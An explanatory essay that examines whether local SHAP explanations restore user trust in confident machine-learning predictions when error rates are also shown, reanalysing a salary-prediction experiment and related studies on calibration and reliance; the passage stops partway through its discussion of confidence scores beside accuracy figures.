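# Whether local explanations restore trust in confident AI predictions when users also see the model's error rate

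## What confidence scores, error rates and local explanations tell a user

Lenders, doctors and courts use machine-learning models to predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay, but a person makes the final decision and must judge how far to trust each prediction. Developers can help by showing the probability the model assigns to the prediction, how often the model errs, or which features of the case led to the prediction. Most experiments have compared these aids with one another to find out which works best.

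In *Why not both?* (2025), Papantonis and Belle combined confidence scores, error rates and local explanations. They gave people recruited online eight facts about a person, including age, education, marital status and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more or less than $100,000 a year. One screen shows that the model predicts less than $100,000 with 84% confidence. It also gives the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model identifies correctly. One chart shows how much each feature contributed to this prediction, with marital status and age among the main influences, and another shows how much each feature matters on average.

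Someone who sees only the 84% may accept the prediction. If they then learn that the model misses four in ten high earners, some doubt seems reasonable, because the model labels every high earner it misses "less than $100,000". The experiment suggested that the chart of reasons restores trust, but this leaves open whether that trust would be deserved.

### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its prediction in a single case. Experimenters usually use thresholds to sort predictions into high and low confidence. In the salary experiment, high-confidence predictions had scores above 80% and low-confidence ones had scores below 65%.

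Users can take such a score at face value only if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Y the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence,

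P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Researchers can't verify calibration exactly from a finite sample, so they group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy has to be measured. In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were markedly more confident than accurate, although a much smaller network from the 1990s was not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked their income-prediction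 models and found that the probabilities matched the outcomes very well. This justified telling participants that a prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar individuals.

### Error rates, recall and precision

A global error rate is how often a model is wrong over many cases, either across all its predictions or within one class. Accuracy is the share it gets right. It matters whether users are told the accuracy (stated accuracy) or see it for themselves as outcomes become known (observed accuracy).

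Class-level figures need more care because people easily confuse the two kinds, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the cases truly in a class that the model identifies. Precision is the share of the cases the model assigns to a class that truly belong there. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people earn more than $100,000. A model identifies 120 of them, a recall of 60%, and correctly labels 760 of the other 800, a recall of 95%. It labels 160 people as high earners and is right about 120, so the precision of that label is 75%. It labels 840 people as low earners and is right about 760, a precision of about 90%. If half of the 1,000 people were high earners and both recall rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 92% for the high-earner label (300 of 325) and fall to 70% for the low-earner label (475 of 675).

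A user who sees a predicted label wants to know how often that label is right, which is the model's precision for that class. Recall is the share of actual members of a class that the model labels correctly, and converting between the two also requires the share of each class in the population. Even researchers can confuse them. Papantonis and Belle define recall correctly in *Why not both?*, but then illustrate its value with a model whose "predictions for this class are correct only 50% of the time", which describes precision.

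### What an error rate adds to a confidence score

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If the model is calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are correct, so its overall accuracy is 78%. A user who already knows that the model is calibrated learns nothing about any single prediction from the 78% figure. A prediction made with 90% confidence still has a 90% chance of being correct. The overall accuracy is lower because it also includes the predictions made with 60% confidence.

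In practice few users know whether a model is calibrated, and here an error rate can serve as evidence. Average confidence in the example is also 78%. If the stated accuracy were 66%, the model would be overconfident on average by 12 points. The figure would not show where. Several quite different models fit the same pair of numbers:

| Model | Right at 90% confidence | Right at 60% confidence | Overall accuracy |
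|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Miscalibrated, errors cancel | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| Overconfident in its confident predictions | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Overconfident in its hesitant predictions | 90% | 30% | 66% |

A prediction made at 90% confidence deserves only 70% in one of the last two rows, while in the other the user should trust it exactly as before. The expected calibration error does not distinguish the two rows, because it is 12 points in both (0.6 × 20 and 0.4 × 30). Comparing average accuracy with average confidence is not enough either, since the two are equal in the second row even though neither confidence level is calibrated. The user can work out how far to trust a prediction only from accuracy broken down by confidence.

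A more basic obstacle is that users can't tell that 66% is too low unless they know the average confidence, which a screen with one score and one error rate doesn't show. They can only compare 90% with 66%, or 90% with 78%. Both look like discrepancies, but only 66% is evidence of a fault.

Researchers call the difference between users' trust in high-confidence and low-confidence predictions a trust gap. Based on the table, a gap of 30 points would be right for the calibrated model. For a model with 66% accuracy, the right gap could be 10 points or 60. If an experiment finds that the gap shrinks when users see an error rate, the change may be a sensible correction or a mistake, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

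Papantonis and Belle justify showing recall by saying that it informs users about the robustness of the model's confidence. Class-level figures can do this when a model is calibrated overall but not within each predicted class. Calibration as defined above averages over the predicted classes, so it can hide a difference between them. Of 100 predictions made at 84% confidence, 75 might be for low earnings and right 69 times (92%), and 25 for high earnings and right 15 times (60%). The model is right 84 times in total, so it counts as calibrated, but its confidence in the high-earnings predictions should be only 60%. Precision figures, shown beside the average confidence for each class, might alert a user to the problem. Recall figures would do so only after the conversion described earlier.

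Calibrated confidence scores can also mislead users who know something the model doesn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, point out that confidence can match accuracy on average but not once the user's own confidence is taken into account. Suppose a model predicts repayment with 90% confidence for each of 100 loan applications. The loan officer sees nothing amiss in 80 of them, and 76 of those borrowers repay. The officer doubts the other 20 because of something learned in conversation that the model never received, and 14 of those borrowers repay. The model is calibrated, since 90 of the 100 repay, but the repayment rate is only 70% when the officer has doubts. The two researchers prove that there are infinitely many decision problems in which perfectly calibrated scores still mislead a sensible user, defined as one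 whose willingness to act never falls when the model's confidence or their own rises. They propose adjusting the scores to fit the user's own confidence. In an experiment with 703 people playing an online card game, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), decisions were better the closer that fit was.

The error rate adds nothing to the confidence score for a user who has no information of their own and knows that the model is calibrated. It gives other users some information, but rarely enough to judge how reliable a particular prediction is.

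### How a local explanation divides up a prediction

A local explanation is an account of why the model made one particular prediction. A global explanation describes what drives its predictions in general. Both charts on the salary screen came from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP splits the model's output for a case x into a sum:

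f(x) = base value + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M.

The base value is the output one would expect without knowing any of the features. Suppose that on average the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to earning more than $100,000, and that for a certain married executive with a degree it assigns 0.84. The chart might then read

0.24 + 0.30 (marital status) + 0.20 (occupation) + 0.10 (education) = 0.84.

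SHAP computes these numbers by revealing the features one at a time and recording how the expected output changes. A feature's contribution can depend on the order. For example, learning only the marital status might raise the expected output from 0.24 to 0.44, learning only the occupation might raise it to 0.34, and learning both might raise it to 0.74. Marital status then adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, while occupation adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives 0.30 for marital status and 0.20 for occupation. Education, in this example, adds 0.10 wherever it comes. The averaging rule is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

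Lundberg and Lee show that only this rule has three properties at once: the contributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's contribution does not shrink if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same. The contributions still depend on how the output is computed when some features are unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, stresses that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice has consequences. One common shortcut treats the features as independent, but age and marital status are plainly related. Two charts of the same prediction, each correct under its own method, can therefore assign different weights to marital status and still sum to 0.84.

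The units can also confuse a lay reader. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the software by default explains classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tool for data in tables, in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.84 becomes about 1.66. Bars of equal length can therefore represent different changes in probability. For example, a contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 90% only to 96%.

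"Local accuracy" means that the bars add up to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the executive actually earned $60,000, the bars would look the same and still sum to 0.84. A user who already has the confidence score therefore gains no independent evidence from seeing it split into three parts. This weakens one of the original hopes for local explanations. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that in uncertain cases no feature might stand out, and that this would put the user on guard. That may happen, but a confidence score of 55% gives the same warning more directly.

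Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the point as a theorem. They consider an ideal decision-maker who sees all the features X and the prediction Ŷ and who knows how these relate to the true outcome. Let R be the best payoff such a person can expect from the information at hand. For any explanation Z computed from the features and the prediction,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

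Z contains only information that was already in X and Ŷ, but no actual user could work all of it out from them. Most people have no idea how the model weighs marital status, and a chart can show them. This teaches them about the model, but to judge the prediction they need to compare it with something they already know. A loan officer who knows that the occupation on the form is out of date, and sees that occupation contributed 0.20, has a good reason to discount the 0.84. An example in the SHAP documentation invites this kind of check: a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of a high income. That looks absurd, but the user cannot tell from the chart whether it is a flaw in the model or a real pattern in the census data.

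Explanations rarely let users verify a model's answer, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that they improve decisions only to the extent that they do. When a model claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace it, but a list of influential features can't be checked this way. If the list agrees with the user's intuition, it may confirm a prejudice, and if it disagrees, the user can often explain the difference away. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think this condition is too strict. They argue that information that reveals little about a case can still help if it prompts people to use what they know. For example, a low accuracy figure may send users back to their own judgement, even though the figure is the same for every case. On both accounts, a user without relevant knowledge has little to gain from a feature chart.

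Users can become more accurate without checking the model's predictions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised users' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so anything that made users defer to the model more would improve their accuracy.

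### Trust, reliance and what a prediction deserves

Trust is a user's attitude towards a prediction or a model, which researchers usually measure with a rating, while reliance is whether the user follows the prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a model at the right moments. Someone may follow a model they distrust because they have no better idea, and *Why not both?* adds that a user may reach the same answer as the model by coincidence.

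The rate of agreement is a poor measure of reliance because it includes cases where the user and the model agreed from the start. Suppose they agree at first on 12 of 20 cases, and the user switches to the model's answer in 6 of the other 8. They end up agreeing on 90% of cases, but the model influenced only 6 of those 18 agreements. The switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the model's answer, is 75%. It isolates the model's influence but doesn't measure whether the user was right to switch.

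Overreliance ordinarily means following the model when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as typically unintentional. The definition works well for recording harm, but it is too harsh a standard for judging users because it relies on hindsight. If a model is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with a user and nothing distinguishes the other 30, the user's best policy is to switch to the model's answer every time, even though this results in 30 errors. Fok and Weld therefore separate reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy.

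*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the second idea into a measure. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is whatever a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose, and anything above it is overreliance. The paper also separates the loss from switching to the AI's answer at the wrong rate from the loss from switching in the wrong cases. For example, suppose a user and a model disagree 100 times. In 60 cases the model is highly confident and is right 54 times, and in the other 40 it is hesitant and is right 16 times. The best policy is to switch only when the model is highly confident, which yields 78 correct answers (54 from the model and 24 from the user). A user who always switches gets 70, and the 8 lost answers are a reliance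 loss. A user who switches in 60 cases picked at random has the right rate but an expected score of only 54, and this shortfall is called a discrimination loss. When Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this did little harm. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

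By the same reasoning, a user's trust in a prediction should match the probability that it is right, given everything the user knows, including any private information and any reason to think the model is miscalibrated. Users' ratings can show whether trust returns when they see an explanation, but judging whether trust should return requires the model's actual accuracy at that level of confidence, or evidence that the user found something in the explanation to check.

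A local explanation can restore trust whether or not that trust is justified. Suppose an error rate of 22% makes a user doubt a prediction at 90% confidence from the calibrated model in the table, and a SHAP chart then removes the doubt. The user is right to trust the prediction, although the chart gave them no reason to. If the prediction instead comes from the model that is right in only 70% of its confident predictions, the chart looks just as orderly and the user's trust rating may rise just as much, even though their doubt was justified.

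## The salary-prediction experiment: how much participants said they trusted the model

Papantonis and Belle took their task from Zhang and colleagues, who had asked people to guess incomes from US census records. The records date from 1994 and state whether each person earned more than $50,000. Prices have roughly doubled since, so Papantonis and Belle raised the threshold to $100,000 in *Why not both?*. They kept 8 of the 14 features and avoided cases where the link between features and income looked out of date.

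Their model combines many small decision trees. After training on 80% of the 48,842 records, it correctly classified about 82% of the rest. Papantonis and Belle wanted participants and the model to be about equally accurate, because Bansal and colleagues had found that people and models with similar accuracy can do better together than either does alone. So they picked 56 cases on which the model's accuracy was 75%. The model was highly confident in half of the cases and much less confident in the other half, and each half was split equally between cases that people would find easy and hard. In a pilot, 15 people felt more confident about the easy cases, as intended, and got 65.6% of all the cases right.

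The main experiment had 112 participants, all US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The abstract of the journal version of *Why not both?* gives the number as 120, but its methods section and conclusion give 112, and the results fit four groups of 28. For example, 64.3% of one group answered one question correctly, which is 18 people out of 28. With 120 participants, each group would have had 30 people, and no whole number out of 30 gives 64.3%.

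### Trials, ratings and groups

In each trial, participants saw a person's profile, predicted the person's salary bracket, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the model's prediction, along with any other information their group received, and gave a final answer. In 12 practice trials, they also learned the true outcome after answering, so every group could see the model make mistakes.

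In each of the 16 main trials, participants rated three statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), without learning the outcome. One statement was about whether they had relied on the model for their final answer, another was about whether they understood how it made decisions, and the third was "I trust the model's prediction for this person". Eight trials had high-confidence predictions and eight had low-confidence predictions, with four easy and four hard cases at each confidence level. In each set of four, two people earned more than $100,000.

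Chance decided which of four groups a participant joined:

- The Prediction group saw only the model's prediction.
- The Local group also saw the confidence score. (The name refers to the score, which applies to a single case. This group saw no local explanation.)
- The Combined group saw the score and an error rate for each class.
- The Explanations group saw all of this and two SHAP charts, one for the case at hand and one for the model in general.

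Papantonis and Belle paid participants $3.00 each, or $3.20 in the Explanations group, which had to work through an introduction to the charts. Participants with more than 12 correct final answers earned another $0.30.

### The trust gap returned and the reliance gap did not

The appendix to the preprint of *Why not both?* lists the gaps between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions in each group, as percentages of the rating scale:

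| Group | Trust gap | p | Self-reported reliance gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1.64% | 1 | 0.15% | 1 |
| Local | 6.34% | 0.035 | 9.87% | < 0.001 |
| Combined | 2.1% | 1 | 1.41% | 1 |
| Explanations | 8.37% | 0.016 | −1.65% | 1 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Papantonis and Belle raised their p-values to account for testing four groups. Because a p-value cannot exceed 1, a value of 1 in the table means only that the adjusted value reached the maximum. The test statistic for trust in the Combined group implies an unadjusted p-value of about 0.33, which is weak evidence of a gap but does not show that the gap was zero.

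People who saw only the prediction trusted confident and hesitant predictions about equally, as one would expect if nothing else on the screen distinguished them. Showing a confidence score produced a gap of 6.34 points between the two. The gap was 2.1 points in the group that also saw error rates and 8.37 points in the group that saw explanations as well. These gaps amount to small differences on a seven-point scale. The Combined and Explanations groups differed by about 6 points, as they would if everyone in the Explanations group had rated three of their eight high-confidence predictions one step higher.

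Reliance showed a different pattern, with people who saw only a confidence score saying they relied almost 10 points more on confident predictions. That gap nearly vanished in the Combined group, and adding explanations did not restore it.

The 2025 journal version of *Why not both?* reports the same test statistics as the 2023 version but gives the trust gaps as 9.58% for Local and 12.3% for Explanations, and the reliance gap for Local as 19.44%. These appear to be the same effects expressed as relative changes. If the Local group's average trust in low-confidence predictions was 66.2% of the scale, a rise of 6.34 points is a rise of 9.58%. The matching baselines are 68.0% for trust in the Explanations group and 50.8% for reliance in the Local group. All three are plausible averages, and the other percentages that differ between the versions convert in the same way.

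### Why explanations might bring trust back

To explain the trust ratings in *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who see only a confidence score sensibly trust confident predictions more. When people also see error rates, they realise that high confidence may not mean high accuracy, so the score influences their trust less. In their account, an explanation lets people inspect the model's reasoning in the case at hand and, if it looks sound, set aside their doubts about the model's general record, which was particularly poor for predictions of more than $100,000.

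Each participant saw only one version of the screen, so the claim that explanations restore trust rests on comparing different people. The experiment did not track whether any one person lost trust after seeing an error rate and regained it after seeing a chart.

The trust ratings could also test this account. If explanations overcome a poor error rate, they should widen the trust gap mainly for predictions of more than $100,000, where the error rate gave people a reason for doubt. The model's record was good for predictions of less than $100,000, so people had little doubt to overcome. Papantonis and Belle break down changes of answer by predicted class, but they don't do the same for trust.

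Their account of reliance is hard to reconcile with their account of trust. They suggest that the Local group relied on the confidence score because it had neither error rates nor reasons. This implies that reasons make reliance depend less on the score, whereas in their account of trust, reasons make trust depend more on it. The two accounts can be reconciled if people in the Explanations group read the chart, made up their own minds and then trusted the prediction because they agreed with it. They would then not feel that they had relied on the model.

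Other ratings support the same conclusion. Trust was 5 points higher in the cases that people found easy than in the hard ones, but reliance was 7.8 points lower. A participant who is sure that a young shop assistant earns less than $100,000, and sees the model predict the same, can readily agree with "I trust the model's prediction for this person" without having needed the model. So the trust statement may partly measure agreement with the model. A longer questionnaire could have separated trust from agreement, but the journal version of *Why not both?* defends single statements because they capture immediate impressions and spare people from answering a longer questionnaire 16 times.

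#### What participants learned from the charts

People in the Explanations group learned something about the model. After the main trials, everyone took a test of nine multiple-choice questions. The Explanations group did better than the Prediction group at naming the features that mattered most and least overall, picking a change to a profile that would reverse the prediction, and guessing what the model would predict for a new person. The Local and Combined groups did no better than the Prediction group on any of these.

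The largest difference came on a question about the main influence on the prediction for a married salesman of 54. In the Explanations group 64.3% answered correctly, and in the other three groups nobody did. The question had eight options, so if the 84 people in those three groups had guessed blindly, about ten would have been right. Their intuitions must have led them away from the correct answer. This was a single question, but it complicates the idea that people recovered their trust because the model's reasons looked sensible to them, since the main reason here was one they would not have guessed. Papantonis and Belle did not ask participants whether the reasons seemed sensible.

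Participants who saw explanations did not do detectably better on the two questions that asked whether a given prediction was correct. The difference from the Prediction group was −0.036 correct answers out of two (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.42). Those questions came without charts, so they test whether people had learned to spot the model's mistakes in general, not whether seeing a chart helps them spot a particular mistake.

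Participants' ratings of their own understanding poorly reflected what they knew. The Explanations group rated its understanding about 8 points higher than the Local and Combined groups did, but not detectably higher than the Prediction group did, which had seen the least information. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who see only a prediction assume the model reasons as they do.

### Whether the gaps differ from one another

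The case for restored trust depends on the gap being wider in the Explanations group than in the Combined group. Papantonis and Belle report a significant gap in one group but not the other, and they do not report a test of the difference between the two gaps. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists inferring a difference from such results as a mistake. Two effects of similar size can differ in significance because the p-value also depends on how much the ratings vary and how many people took part.

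*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment that also concerned trust. The hormone oxytocin changed how much money people handed over in a game that required trust (p = 0.04) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust between people, but they had not tested whether its effects in the two games differed. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an earlier survey of neuroscience that found this mistake in about half of the articles where it could have been made.

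*Why not both?* reports one test across all the groups. The effect of the model's confidence on trust depended on the group (p = 0.002), so the four gaps are probably not all equal. This is called an interaction, and it shows only that the trend differs among at least some of the groups (*Interaction effect*). The Local and Explanations groups saw a confidence score, but the Prediction group never did, so it had little reason to trust confident predictions more. That expected difference could produce the whole interaction even if error rates and explanations had no effect on trust. A test of only the three groups that saw a score would have been more informative.

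The published figures allow a rough version of the missing comparison. The journal version of *Why not both?* adds a standardised effect size for each significant gap, 0.596 for trust in the Local group and 0.608 in the Explanations group. If these are the average gap divided by its standard deviation across participants, which fits the test statistics, then the standard deviations are about 11 and 14 points. Suppose the Combined group's lies somewhere in that range. The comparisons then come out roughly as follows, without any allowance for multiple tests:

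| Comparison | Difference in trust gap | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| Local minus Combined (adding error rates) | 4.2 points | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Explanations minus Combined (adding charts) | 6.3 points | 0.06 to 0.10 |

A 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding charts would run from about −1 to 13 points, so the data are compatible with a large recovery of trust or with none. The evidence that error rates reduced trust in the first place is even weaker.

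The same arithmetic gives a clearer result for reliance than for trust. The Local group's reliance gap was 8.5 points wider than the Combined group's (p about 0.01) and 11.5 points wider than the Explanations group's (p about 0.001 or less). The best-supported finding is that people who also saw error rates no longer said they relied more on confident predictions, and that adding explanations did not change this.

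Other studies routinely make direct comparisons. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in a single analysis and found no significant difference in self-reported reliance (p = 0.40).

### Which predictions gained or lost trust

Even if the gaps do differ, a smaller gap could mean either lower trust in confident predictions, as Papantonis and Belle suppose, or higher trust in low-confidence ones. Averaged over all predictions, trust did not differ detectably among the four groups (p = 0.601), so explanations did not clearly raise trust overall. Judging whether they raised trust in confident predictions requires the average ratings at each confidence level, which *Why not both?* shows in a chart but does not list.

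Some of these averages follow from the two ways of expressing the gaps. The relative changes in the journal version imply that low-confidence predictions received 66% of the scale in the Local group, 68% in the Explanations group and about 69% over all four groups. The Prediction and Combined groups must then have averaged about 71% between them. Adding the gaps gives the ratings for high-confidence predictions:

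| Group | Trust in low-confidence predictions | Trust in high-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 66% | 73% |
| Prediction and Combined, averaged | 71% | 72% |
| Explanations | 68% | 76% |

Trust in confident predictions was almost the same in the top two rows, but the Local group trusted low-confidence predictions less. If the Combined group was close to the average in the middle row, then showing error rates reduced trust in confident predictions only slightly and mostly increased trust in low-confidence ones.

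That could plausibly happen because the Combined group read that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted less than $100,000. Someone who sees such a prediction made with 60% confidence could well find the 91% reassuring. But the middle row mixes two kinds of prediction that can't be separated using the published numbers, and the Combined group may have trusted both kinds less than the Prediction group did.

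The bottom row is more favourable to Papantonis and Belle. The Explanations group reported the most trust in confident predictions, about 4 points more than the Local group, which had seen no error rates. If that difference is real, the explanations raised trust above its level with a confidence score alone, rather than just restoring it.

### What else set the Explanations group apart

Besides seeing a reason for each prediction, people in the Explanations group had to pass a quiz that no other group took, including the Combined group. They read an introduction to the charts and answered three questions about them, and *Why not both?* excludes anyone who got fewer than two right. Everyone also had to pass two attention checks. The quiz probably removed some people who were careless or uneasy with numbers, and such people might also have paid less attention to the confidence score. A group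 without them could show a wider trust gap even if the charts had no effect. Papantonis and Belle do not report how many people the quiz excluded. Giving every group a similarly difficult quiz, or analysing everyone assigned to a group, would have dealt with the problem.

The experiment also showed the local and global charts together. If explanations did affect trust, the cause could be the explanation of the single case, as Papantonis and Belle assume, or the general picture of what drives the model. Someone who learns that the model relies mostly on marital status, age and education may decide that the model is sensible and take its confidence scores more seriously, without studying the chart for any particular person. A group that saw only the local chart would have shown whether case-by-case inspection matters.

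A third possibility is that the local chart made the confidence score more vivid. A confident prediction tends to come with bars that push strongly in one direction, while a low-confidence one has bars that are short or cancel out, so people in the Explanations group saw the model's confidence both as a number and as a picture. A plain gauge showing 84% might have widened the trust gap just as much. The reliance ratings are some evidence against this explanation, because a more vivid score should also have widened the reliance gap, and that gap did not widen.

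The design also lacks a group that saw confidence scores and explanations without error rates. Papantonis and Belle's account is that explanations bypass the doubt that error rates create, which means that explanations should widen the trust gap more when people have seen error rates than when they have not. Four groups would be enough to test this:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
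| Confidence score only | 6.34% (Local) | not tested |
| Confidence score and error rates | 2.1% (Combined) | 8.37% (Explanations) |

If the missing gap were also about 8%, explanations would have added about 2 points to the trust gap for people who had not seen error rates and about 6 for people who had, as the account requires. If it were 12% or 13%, explanations would have added about 6 points whether or not people had seen error rates, so the doubts raised by the error rates would not explain the increase. Even with this design, it would be hard to distinguish the two possibilities with 28 people in each group, because each gap is uncertain by several points.

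Papantonis and Belle set the model's accuracy at 75% across the chosen cases but do not report it separately for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, so the published figures do not show how wide the trust gap between the two should have been. If the model was much more accurate when it was confident, the Combined group's gap was too small. If it was 75% accurate at both levels, the Combined group's small gap was close to ideal, and the Explanations group's wider gap was a mistake.

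## Confidence shown with overall accuracy, without explanations

The salary experiment had only 28 people in each group, so it left unclear whether an error rate by itself makes people trust confident predictions less. Ming Yin of Purdue University and several co-authors have studied parts of this question in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. The participants saw no explanations, and any accuracy figure they received covered all of a model's predictions instead of one class.

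### An accuracy figure on its own

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach gave participants profiles from real speed-dating events. Each profile described a person and their date, and included the person's ratings of the date for qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. Participants predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. After 20 of the 40 cases, participants saw how accurate they and the model had been so far.

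Participants saw the observed accuracy on the halfway screen. They never learned the outcome of any single case, so this figure, too, was a summary.

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no figure for the model's accuracy, and the rest read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of other speed daters. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. People switched to the model's answer more often when the stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before the halfway screen but only 1.4% after it. Offering some participants a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

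People who were told nothing about the model's accuracy followed it about as often as people who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, and less often than people who read 90% or 95%. So people followed the model more when they saw a high accuracy, but did not clearly follow it less when they saw a low one. Perhaps they expected little from a model that predicts romantic interest, so 60% did not disappoint them. An error rate can lower trust only if people had assumed a better one. This comparison relies on which differences were statistically significant, so it could miss a small drop in how often people followed the model.

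Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy. When the halfway screen showed 100%, people who had read at the start that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When the screen showed 55%, the two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.5). A third experiment compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90% and found a difference even after people had seen 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart. People also seemed to compare the model's accuracy with their own. They tended to trust it more after learning that it had been more accurate than they were on the first 20 cases, unless its observed accuracy was far below its stated accuracy.

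### What people go by without an accuracy figure

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) used the same speed-dating task and found that people who know nothing about a model's accuracy judge it by how often it agrees with them. The experiment began with 20 cases in which most people feel sure of their answer, though they are not always right. Three versions of the model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, and each was right 70% of the time. All 301 participants then saw identical predictions for ten cases that people find hard to judge.

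Participants whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answers about half a standard deviation more often than those whose model had agreed least. They also followed it more when it was wrong. Someone who judges a model by whether it agrees with them will trust it too much if it shares their mistakes, and too little if it could correct them.

In another experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. This figure then determined how much they followed the model, and earlier agreement with it no longer detectably increased their reliance. People who learned that the model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had often agreed with them, but they followed it slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.166). Lu and Yin suggest that someone who keeps disagreeing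 with a model, and then learns that it is usually right, starts to doubt their own judgement. An overall accuracy figure gives little information about any one prediction, but here people relied on it instead of on their earlier agreement with the model, which was a worse guide.

### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added confidence scores to the speed-dating task. They assigned 1,224 people at random to eight groups, covering every combination of three factors:

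- The model's confidence was between 50% and 80% in every case, or between 80% and 100% in every case.
- Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%.
- Its observed accuracy on the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%.

The screen repeated the stated accuracy beside each prediction, and in the second half it also repeated the observed accuracy. In the first half, all groups with the same observed accuracy saw the same predicted answers. In the second half, all eight groups saw the same 20 predicted answers, 16 of which were correct. Differences in trust therefore came from the accuracy figures rather than the predictions.

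After each final answer, participants estimated the probability that the model's prediction was correct, which Rechkemmer and Yin call belief in its accuracy. The study also measured the switching rate and how often participants' final answers agreed with the model's. At the end, participants rated how much they had trusted the model in each half, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The supplement to *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, by Rechkemmer and Yin, reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the groups whose model was 55% accurate in the first half, and the second is for the groups whose model was 95% accurate.

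| Outcome | Confidence, first half | Stated accuracy, first half | Confidence, second half | Stated accuracy, second half | Observed accuracy, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in accuracy | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

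Confidence scores had a large effect on how likely people thought the predictions were to be correct, but little effect on their trust or on whether they followed the model. With the 55% accurate model, people who saw high scores thought its predictions were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct, but they reported no more trust. High scores may have led people to follow the model slightly more in the first half, but the evidence is weak. In the second half, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on switching runs from −0.08 to 0.15, which rules out anything but a small effect.

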